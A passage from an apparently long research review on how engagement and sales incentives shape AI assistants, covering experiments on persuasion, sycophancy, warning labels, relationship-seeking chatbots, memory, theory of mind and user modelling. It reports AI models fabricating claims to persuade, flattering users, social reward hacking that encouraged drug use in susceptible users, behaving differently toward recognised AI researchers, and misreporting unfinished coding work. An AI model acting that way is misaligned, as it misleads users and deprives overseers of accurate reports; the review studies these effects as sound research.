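The shopping results come from one short session with cheap books, chosen by people who knew they were in a study. Somebody buying a car or a pension would probably check the chatbot's claims elsewhere. Over months of use, people might come to trust an assistant and be more easily persuaded by it, or they might stop listening after enough disappointing recommendations. The experiment also told the models to sell, so it doesn't show what they would learn if a company rewarded them for selling.

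The best evidence on trained persuasion with real people comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring its arguments to the person. In one method, a reward model predicted how far each draft reply would shift the person's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted shift. Chai used the same technique to select replies that would keep people talking.

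Persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made more of those claims false. This does not prove that people were persuaded by the false claims, since a model that makes more claims has more chances to get something wrong. A model trained to sell might not become as inaccurate, because a shop can check product descriptions against a catalogue.

The shopping models, which were given instructions but not trained on sales, mostly made accurate claims and steered people through emphasis and omission. In the e-book experiment, fabrication was only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about a flight's price, length or stopovers. The political study and the laboratory experiments in which models invented evidence to persuade a simulated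 juror suggest that an assistant trained on sales could be more persuasive than the models in the e-book experiment, and could also make more false claims.

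## Experiments with people: agreeable, warm and remembering assistants

A company that profits from return visits has a commercial reason to build an assistant that leaves people worse off only if people prefer such an assistant. They will leave if they dislike it, and if it does them good, the company's interests match theirs. Experiments on assistants that are agreeable, friendly or able to remember users therefore have to measure both which assistants people prefer and how those assistants affect them. Researchers have measured preferences fairly well, but they have mostly relied on indirect measures of the effects, such as whether someone intends to apologise.

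### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it. The table shows the effect of endorsement, measured mostly on seven-point scales.

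| Measure | Effect of endorsement (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

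Another 1,605 people took part in two experiments with imagined conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A single agreeable reply made participants more certain that they were right, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

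People clearly preferred the agreeable chatbot, but whether it left them worse off is less certain. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and someone who stops apologising for a friend's bad behaviour may be better off. The effects were also measured against a chatbot that disapproved, which may have made people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

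In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, warm, informal replies influenced people's judgements no more than machine-like replies that gave the same verdict. In the other, participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but that belief did not increase the reply's influence on them.

The researchers also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where Reddit readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

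### Warning labels

Some proposed laws would require chatbots to carry warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, while others saw a permanent banner with one of three messages: that the chatbot was AI, that it might also "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or that such agreement had also harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

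The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and intention to return by 0.11 to 0.15. But participants felt just as understood, and no label clearly changed how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The stronger labels may still have helped a little, since the margins of error are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, endorsement had raised that belief by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the reported margins. At best, a label would undo about a third of the effect. It would also reduce return visits somewhat, which gives companies a reason to avoid labels even though they do little for users. Labels on sponsored books were similarly weak, since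 most people still followed the chatbot's recommendation.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people regularly confide in an agreeable chatbot, which a single conversation cannot show. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral version that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Some experiments also included a version that challenged the user.

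In a test of preferences, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which. Asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

In the longest experiment, 1,364 people had either 12 conversations with one of the chatbots over three weeks or none. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

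They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers think that an effortlessly understanding chatbot makes other people seem less understanding by comparison. In a separate experiment, after a single agreeable conversation, 592 people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

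This is some of the best evidence that people can prefer an assistant that makes part of their life worse, but the harm was small. Participants spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, and their general mood was no different. Of the four main outcomes the researchers specified in advance, only the preference for AI advice changed. Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating. The experiment also can't show whether the effect would grow over a year or fade as people got used to the flattery.

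### Assistants that seek a relationship

A chatbot can act like a friend without agreeing with everything. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to humour, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. They then added it in different amounts:

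new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector.

The model was most relationship-seeking at λ = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

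Over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions on average 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and 5.4 points more likeable, but not more helpful. The difference in engagement fell from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth, because participants came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the cold ones more so.

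Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to the friendly versions reported feeling 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction, though usually in much milder forms.

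Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health, but this does not show that it harmed them. Sadness at the end of a conversation could also reflect the loss of something people valued. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot.

A company that compared ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much users would enjoy a friendlier assistant a month later. But the clingiest version would not necessarily be best for the company, because both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate levels of clinginess. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 already behaved like their Llama at λ = 0.28, so comparisons with the cold versions exaggerate what a company could gain by making an ordinary assistant friendlier.

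### The OpenAI and MIT trial

People often cite a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum.

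| Comparison | Who decided | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Voice rather than text | Researchers, at random | More time with ChatGPT; slightly less loneliness and dependence, adjusting for time spent |
| Personal topics rather than free choice | Researchers, at random | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence, adjusting for time spent |
| More minutes a day | Participants | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use; less socialising |
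| End of the month rather than the start | Nobody; everyone used ChatGPT | Slightly less loneliness; less socialising |

The alarming results are correlations with how long participants chose to talk to ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month may talk to it more because they are lonely, so the correlations do not show that the extra use caused harm. The changes over the month are also hard to interpret, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain them. Including such a group is feasible, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which some people chatted with Replika while others played word games.

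Even the randomised results need careful interpretation. The expected differences were tiny, at most 0.04 points for loneliness between voice and text on a scale from 1 to 4. They also depend on adjusting for time spent, which was affected by whether people used voice or text. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16, so five minutes a day was above average in the text group but below average in the engaging-voice group. If lonely people talk more, comparing people who spent the same amount of time would make voice look better than it was.

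The trial offers little evidence that engagement conflicts with wellbeing. People spent about 11% longer a day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but did not fare clearly worse. Among people already emotionally dependent on the chatbot after the first week, the engaging voice led to less dependence than text by the end of the trial, after adjustment.

The trial also does not test very heavy use. Its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, far below the two hours that Character.AI reported. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), states that 2,539 people joined the trial, so more than 60% did not complete it. The same report examines records of about 6,000 of ChatGPT's heaviest users and finds that most had few emotional conversations, while a small group had a great many. If chatbots do serious harm mainly within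 such a group, an average over a thousand volunteers could easily miss it.

### Does memory add flattery or help?

Memory gives an assistant more information about what a user would like to hear. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the students' conversations or short profiles based on them, and had another model judge how agreeable the advice was.

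Profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, which became 25% more agreeable when it had the full conversations. A long artificial conversation also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable, so some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either profiles or full conversations, which suggests that a company can build memory without much extra flattery. To complement this study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested invented users, separating the effect of a profile that matches the user from the effect of personal context in general.

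Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate political explanations. Two models' explanations reflected a student's views more closely when the models had context, but only if they had inferred those views correctly. The ratings do not distinguish explanations that start from what a reader already cares about, which could be useful, from those that leave out the case against the reader's position, which could be harmful.

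Evidence that memory helps is weaker than its popularity with companies suggests. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants' chatbots access to earlier conversations, but this didn't change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. Their participants had short conversations on assigned subjects, however. Memory would probably matter more to somebody managing an illness or a long project, which neither experiment tested. People can also feel closer to a chatbot over time without it. In the three-week experiment, they felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

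### Flattery or good manners?

Many studies of sycophancy count friendly behaviour as a symptom of it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures penalise a useful social skill called conversational receptiveness, which means showing that you have understood another person's view while remaining willing to disagree. Suppose a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A receptive and independent model would acknowledge the poem's appeal but say that it has serious flaws, while a sycophantic model would praise it.

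Isley and colleagues examined four common signs of "social" sycophancy: validating the user, being indirect, accepting the user's framing and being positive. They looked only at answers that told a Reddit poster they were in the wrong, so none of them sided with the poster on the main question. The more signs an answer showed, the more receptive it was, with a correlation of 0.64.

The researchers then had a model rewrite human replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored much higher for sycophancy. In an experiment with 200 people, readers rated receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Readers who blamed the poster liked the rewrites at least as much. Model-written replies, which were already fairly receptive, improved by only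 0.13 points.

To measure real deference, Isley and colleagues presented each conflict once in the poster's own voice and once in the third person. A model scored 1 on a conflict if it blamed the poster less in the first-person version, 0 if it blamed them more, and 0.5 if its verdict was the same. An average of 0.5 means that who told the story made no overall difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

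Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, so softer verdicts now outnumbered harsher ones by about 12 percentage points. When the model gave its judgement first and then rewrote the answer more receptively, the score rose only to 0.48. Gemini showed a similar pattern. An assistant can therefore be both considerate and candid, but its developers have to protect the candour separately.

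The critique covers only moral advice, and its automated measure of receptiveness correlates only moderately with human ratings (0.48). Its readers judged replies to strangers, but people who are told that they themselves are in the wrong may prefer to hear that they are not. The test for deference also cannot detect a model that excuses everybody, because such a model would give the same verdict whoever was speaking and score exactly 0.5.

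An earlier review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), criticises the studies it examined because none had measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. It suggests using a term such as "agreeableness bias" when nobody has asked people about the behaviour. The newer experiments do ask, and the answers complicate this proposal, because Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the agreeable chatbot as objective or honest. A measure based only on whether people notice flattery would therefore miss much of the sycophancy.

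### Which findings survive

The receptiveness critique does not overturn the finding that a chatbot's agreement affects people's judgement. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, and they tested a warm tone separately. People's judgements changed with the chatbot's verdict but not with its tone. The critique does not undermine the warning-label results either, because everyone in that experiment talked to the same sycophantic chatbot. Kirk and colleagues studied friendliness, so their findings do not depend on the definition of sycophancy.

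The evidence is weaker for claims about how sycophantic current assistants are, especially claims based on counts of validation or positive language. Cheng and colleagues used a better measure, counting explicit endorsement of an action. But they treated Reddit's verdict as the human consensus. In the study by Isley and colleagues, participants cleared the poster 27% of the time even when both Reddit's top comment and a model had blamed the poster. The 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested are also old by now.

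Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, chose to reduce endorsement because of its demonstrated effect on people. Their method has a model simulate how others involved in a conflict would react to each possible answer, and trains it to prefer answers that none of them would reject. This cut endorsement of stated plans to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. Automated judges produced those figures, so they do not measure whether users would come back to the less agreeable model.

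The critique applies more strongly to the three-week experiment. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers had a second model remove validating and affirming language from its answers, which probably made it less receptive as well as less sycophantic. People who chose the sycophantic version because it made them feel understood might have been just as happy with one that did so while disagreeing with them. If so, a company could keep its users without flattering them. Cheng and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, since agreement made people more likely to return and a warm tone did not. But warmth is not the same as receptiveness, and a direct test would compare a candid, receptive chatbot with an agreeable one and record which one people went back to.

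## Do social skills and user modelling help or harm alignment?

To disagree with a user kindly, an assistant has to infer what the user believes and how they are likely to take an answer. Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs, intentions and feelings theory of mind. This ability could help with alignment, the task of making AI systems act on people's goals and values, because people rarely state those in full. But it also helps a system work out what somebody would like to hear.

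### Understanding what people mean

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return. The user may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work, and an assistant that guesses correctly is more useful than one that follows the literal words. It can also leave out what the user already knows. Wrong guesses do more harm once an assistant can act. For instance, it might take complaints about a boss as a request to send a resignation letter.

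Consumer products provide varied evidence about such misunderstandings, because people bring them vague requests, bad moods and half-formed plans, and often correct the assistant in the next message. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, 2026) describes a method that writes a readable summary of each user and gives it to the model. GPT-4o's answers with the summaries beat its ordinary answers in 72% of comparisons. But we can't tell from a win rate whether the model understood people better or only pleased them more.

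People's goals can also change as they use an assistant. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other. Such a system would have to weigh immediate comfort against long-term growth, help people without making their choices for them, and offer company without displacing friends. This would be hard to do without some model of the user.

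### Using the same inferences against people

Kirk and colleagues also describe "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social and emotional cues to earn a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the user's wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. The laboratory models that learned to encourage drug use only in susceptible users had to infer which users were susceptible. Users' attachment can also make a system harder to withdraw, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

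Models may also adapt to the people who test them. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5 was 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 expressed less confidence to her than to an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

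The average effect for well-known AI figures was small, about 1.4 points of confidence. Claude became more modest and graded answers more harshly, so the effect was not flattery. But a researcher whom the model recognises may not see the behaviour that other users see. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so reading it would not reveal the problem.

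### One user, two rewards

Suppose a user writes, "I always mess things up. Anyway, here's my plan for a coffee van. Is it any good?" The van would have to sell an unrealistic 400 cups a day to break even. The assistant can criticise the plan bluntly, make the same criticism kindly, or flatter the user.

Suppose also that one in ten people who submit such plans show self-doubt. An approval reward is the chance that the user gives a thumbs-up, and an accuracy reward is the chance that the user can explain the flaw afterwards. All the figures are invented.

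| Answer | Approval, doubtful user | Approval, other users | Accuracy, doubtful user | Accuracy, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Kind criticism | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flattery | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model that cannot detect self-doubt has to treat everyone alike, so training depends on the average reward across all users. A model that can detect it learns a separate response for the doubtful user. With β at 0.05 and a reference model equally likely to give any of the three answers, the RLHF formula predicts what the doubtful user will get:

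| Reward | Detects self-doubt? | Blunt criticism | Kind criticism | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No | 18% | 68% | 14% |
| Approval | Yes | Under 1% | 12% | 88% |
| Accuracy | No | 62% | 38% | Under 1% |
| Accuracy | Yes | 2% | 98% | Under 1% |

Noticing the user's self-doubt makes the model better at whatever training rewards, so the model becomes much kinder under the accuracy reward and much more flattering under the other. The accuracy reward makes it kinder only because that reward measures what the user understood. If it only checked whether the answer mentioned the flaw, blunt and kind criticism would score the same, and the model would gain nothing by noticing how the user felt.

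*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) offers some evidence that the goal matters in this way. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, models gave more sycophantic answers, and the change was sharpest when they could reason briefly first. Reasoning did less to strengthen the effect of an instruction to be informative, so extra skill may not serve both goals equally.

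### Do assistants misread their users?

Some flattery may come from poor user modelling. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what was probably on a user's mind. When users asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation".

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that detect such assumptions in a model's internal activity, and used them to strengthen or weaken the assumptions while the model wrote. Weakening the assumption that users wanted emotional support or validation generally made answers less validating. An automated quality score fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when they suppressed sycophancy directly. The method did little to reduce factual errors. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the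 user wanted objectivity made answers vaguer.

People often want different things from a chatbot than from a friend. When a message hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% of answers named emotional support or reassurance if the message was to a person, but 58% did if it was to an AI. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which may explain part of the gap. People also may not prefer what they expect, since those who discussed real quarrels were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side.

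Removing social inference altogether would be a poor way to reduce sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy is one case of a model revising its answer in response to new information, in which the model gives too much weight to the user's unsupported word. Suppressing sycophancy therefore risks making models less responsive to context in general. A model can also become less flattering by becoming more suspicious of users. In *Social Priors* (2026), training an OLMo model to expect antisocial users made it less validating, but 40% of its descriptions of users included terms such as manipulation, deception or coercion.

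### Tests of theory of mind

In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the person taking the test must say where Sally will look. Language models have probably read many versions of this story, so newer tests require the models to use what they infer.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. Each copy played someone with a particular job. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "flour", "anchor", "biscuit" and "time".

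- If both know the other's job, they should choose "biscuit", which suits a baker and a sailor.
- If only the baker knows, both should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of baking.
- If neither knows, both should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of 14 models tested, succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the others succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time in the second. Even Gemini struggled in the third unless the researchers prompted it to consider what its partner knew. Weaker models often treated their private knowledge as shared, a mistake that would also lead an assistant to skip a step the user needed.

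*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and directing people between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although its results varied more with the setting. Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. The researchers consider this a good sign for alignment, but it is weak evidence of honesty because people showed the same pattern, and creating a false belief is harder because it requires hiding something.

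Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) also found uneven abilities across the 46 kinds of test in *CogToM*, even in models as recent as GPT-5.1. Later models may have overcome some of these weaknesses. A high score would not show how a model uses the skill, since a good tutor and a good swindler would both do well.

### Persuading people of the truth

Conversations with AI can correct false beliefs that are otherwise hard to change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about recent attacks. The first (472 people) followed the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and the second (1,042 people) followed the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. A conversation with a model aimed at changing their minds reduced these beliefs more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did.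 One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was lower in only some analyses.

These conversations worked mainly because of the evidence they contained. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI persuasion remained effective when researchers disclosed its aim, halved the length of the replies or replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. It became much less effective only when they told the model to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Participants' accounts also linked larger changes to factual argument rather than to rapport or appeals to empathy.

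This supports only part of the case for social skills. The model had to understand which claims a person found convincing so it could answer them, but it did not need to befriend anyone. A company could therefore build an assistant that corrects false beliefs without giving it a clingy personality or a detailed emotional profile of each user. The researchers also chose the model's goal and had no financial interest in the conversation. In the political experiments described earlier, methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

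### Who can see the user model?

A model forms a picture of its user during a conversation, even with memory switched off. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a display that shows this picture and lets the user change it. TalkTuner uses probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model.

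The chatbot's estimates about the user affected its answers. It had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. In a study with 19 people, one participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got only eight days after setting their status to low. A woman in the study got better answers after setting her gender to male.

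After six exchanges, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). Some participants found the display uncomfortable, and several worried that companies would use the information for targeted ads, but they strongly wanted to see and control it.

Later work shows that such a display is hard to make reliable. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested probes trained on prompts that contained explicit clues about the user. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. The researchers' own method, which learns from natural conversations, scored about 0.7. When they used it to change one trait in a Llama model's picture of the user, it worked in 78% of tests, but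 each of the other traits changed 37% of the time on average. A user who corrected their age might therefore unknowingly change the model's estimate of their income.

Giving users full control over the model's estimate of them would also create a safety problem. When Holmov and colleagues changed the model's estimate of the user's intentions from hostile to benign, the model refused 62% of harmful requests instead of 98%. A company could reasonably let people see this estimate without letting them edit it.

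Users can also benefit from seeing a chatbot's own tendencies. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a live display of six chatbot traits, including sycophancy, in an experiment with 246 participants. The display improved their predictions and judgements of the chatbot's behaviour and reduced their overconfidence. An earlier version, in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025), increased users' trust. That trust gives companies a commercial reason to offer such displays, but it also makes inaccurate displays dangerous.

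At present the company can see far more of what the model infers about a user than the user can. ChatGPT users can read their saved notes but not what the model infers as they type. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread have turned Claude's internal activity into text that reveals traits such as a user's gender. Giving users the same view would help them notice mistakes and unwelcome profiling. But it would not change what the company rewards, so the coffee-van owner might see "wants reassurance" on the screen and still get flattery.

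### Would these skills arrive anyway?

Much of this ability comes from learning to predict text. Anthropic notes that to continue a story in which David gives his friend Linda a lukewarm reference, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. General improvements in reasoning seem to help too. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that reasoning models are more robust to changes in the tests. Companies have strong reasons to improve reasoning for coding and science.

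Targeted training can still speed up the development of social skills. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers quickly contested the strong claim that theory of mind simply emerges with scale. It also reports that GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did little better than chance on a set of deliberately difficult stories about people's beliefs, and that training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Engagement revenue could pay for similar training, but so could sales of tutoring or customer service systems, and a research team can generate the stories without any users.

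Engagement revenue therefore probably has little effect on when models learn to reason about beliefs, which weakens the argument from differential technological development. The revenue could matter more for skills that depend on observing the same people for months, such as predicting when someone will lose interest or which tone will bring them back. Internet text contains few such records, but companies with popular chat products collect them every day.

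## Measuring wellbeing and task success instead of engagement

A company that stops training on clicks and return visits still has to decide which answers to reward and which version of its assistant to release. Researchers and developers have proposed five main replacements. Each is closer than engagement to what people want from an assistant, but is still a proxy.

| Measure | What it records | When | Who judges | How it can go wrong |
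|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user's job got done | At the end of the task | A program, the user or another model | The model claims success, or does work the user wanted to learn |
| Delayed survey | Satisfaction or regret | Days or weeks later | The user | Unhappy users leave before the survey |
| Expert rating | Whether answers meet professional standards | After the conversation | Specialists, or a model applying their rules | Longer answers collect more points |
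| Wellbeing scale | Mood, relationships, satisfaction with life | Before and after weeks of use | The user | The company picks the scale that makes its product look best |
| Manipulation test | How often a model uses listed tactics | Usually before release | Usually another model | The model learns the test, or uses tactics that are not on the list |

### Getting the job done

Task completion is a useful measure for code or a hotel booking, where somebody can check the result, but it is less useful for personal advice. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help weigh the options without giving an answer, so nobody can say at the end of the chat whether it succeeded.

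Completing a task can also be the wrong goal: a student who has the assistant write an essay completes the task but learns little. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for that. Learning and skill development was the weakest area, with corresponding rates of 45.9% and 16.3%, while emotional support was a common strength.

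Models sometimes misreport their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, such as false claims to have finished or checked something. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If a company rewarded a model for reporting success and didn't check the work, it would be training the model to misreport.

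### Asking people later

A survey a week after a conversation can catch regret that a thumbs-up misses. The trouble is the number of people it takes. For an A/B test with two equal groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share of satisfied users and d is the change the company wants to detect. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. If p is 50% and d is one percentage point, each group needs 39,200 replies. If only a tenth of users reply, the company has to ask about 400,000 people in each group.

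Clicks are easier to collect than survey answers, since nobody has to answer a question and the results arrive within seconds, but they do not necessarily carry more information. Detecting a 2% relative change in a click-through rate of 1% takes about 3.9 million showings per group, or roughly 390,000 users who each see ten ads. Return visits are easier still to measure, because the company knows whether every user came back. With a return rate of 50%, a 2% relative change is one percentage point, and detecting it takes only 39,200 users per group.

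Cost can justify a start-up's decision not to survey its users, but it is a weak reason for OpenAI, which could survey 800,000 people by contacting less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Tracking rare harms costs more because it requires larger samples. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Detecting a 10% relative increase in that figure, to 0.165%, would take about 1.1 million people per group, even if everybody replied.

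A larger sample does not correct a satisfaction survey if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all users are satisfied with both the old and the new version, and 10% of users normally answer the survey. The new version drives away some unhappy users, so only 9% of the unhappy group answers. The survey then reports 52.6% satisfaction, a gain of 2.6 points, although satisfaction has not changed. Paying a random sample of the people who didn't reply to answer the survey would expose the error.

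The wording of response buttons can also distort a measure of satisfaction. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, and its published example has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither suits a user who wants to stop because the chat was useless. If OpenAI counted presses of "This was helpful" as satisfaction, it would overestimate how helpful ChatGPT was.

### Wellbeing scales

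Psychologists have questionnaires that measure broader outcomes. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements about their lives. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

On this scale, "engagement" means absorption in what one is doing, and one question is how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy. Someone who spends five hours a night with a companion character could score very high on engagement. A company that used this scale would have to look at the relationship scores separately.

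A chatbot is also a small part of most people's lives, so its effect on such scales is likely to be small. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, more than six times the number in the whole trial by OpenAI and MIT. Averages over a few hundred people will usually show no clear effect, even if the assistant is mildly good or bad for them.

### What happened on social media

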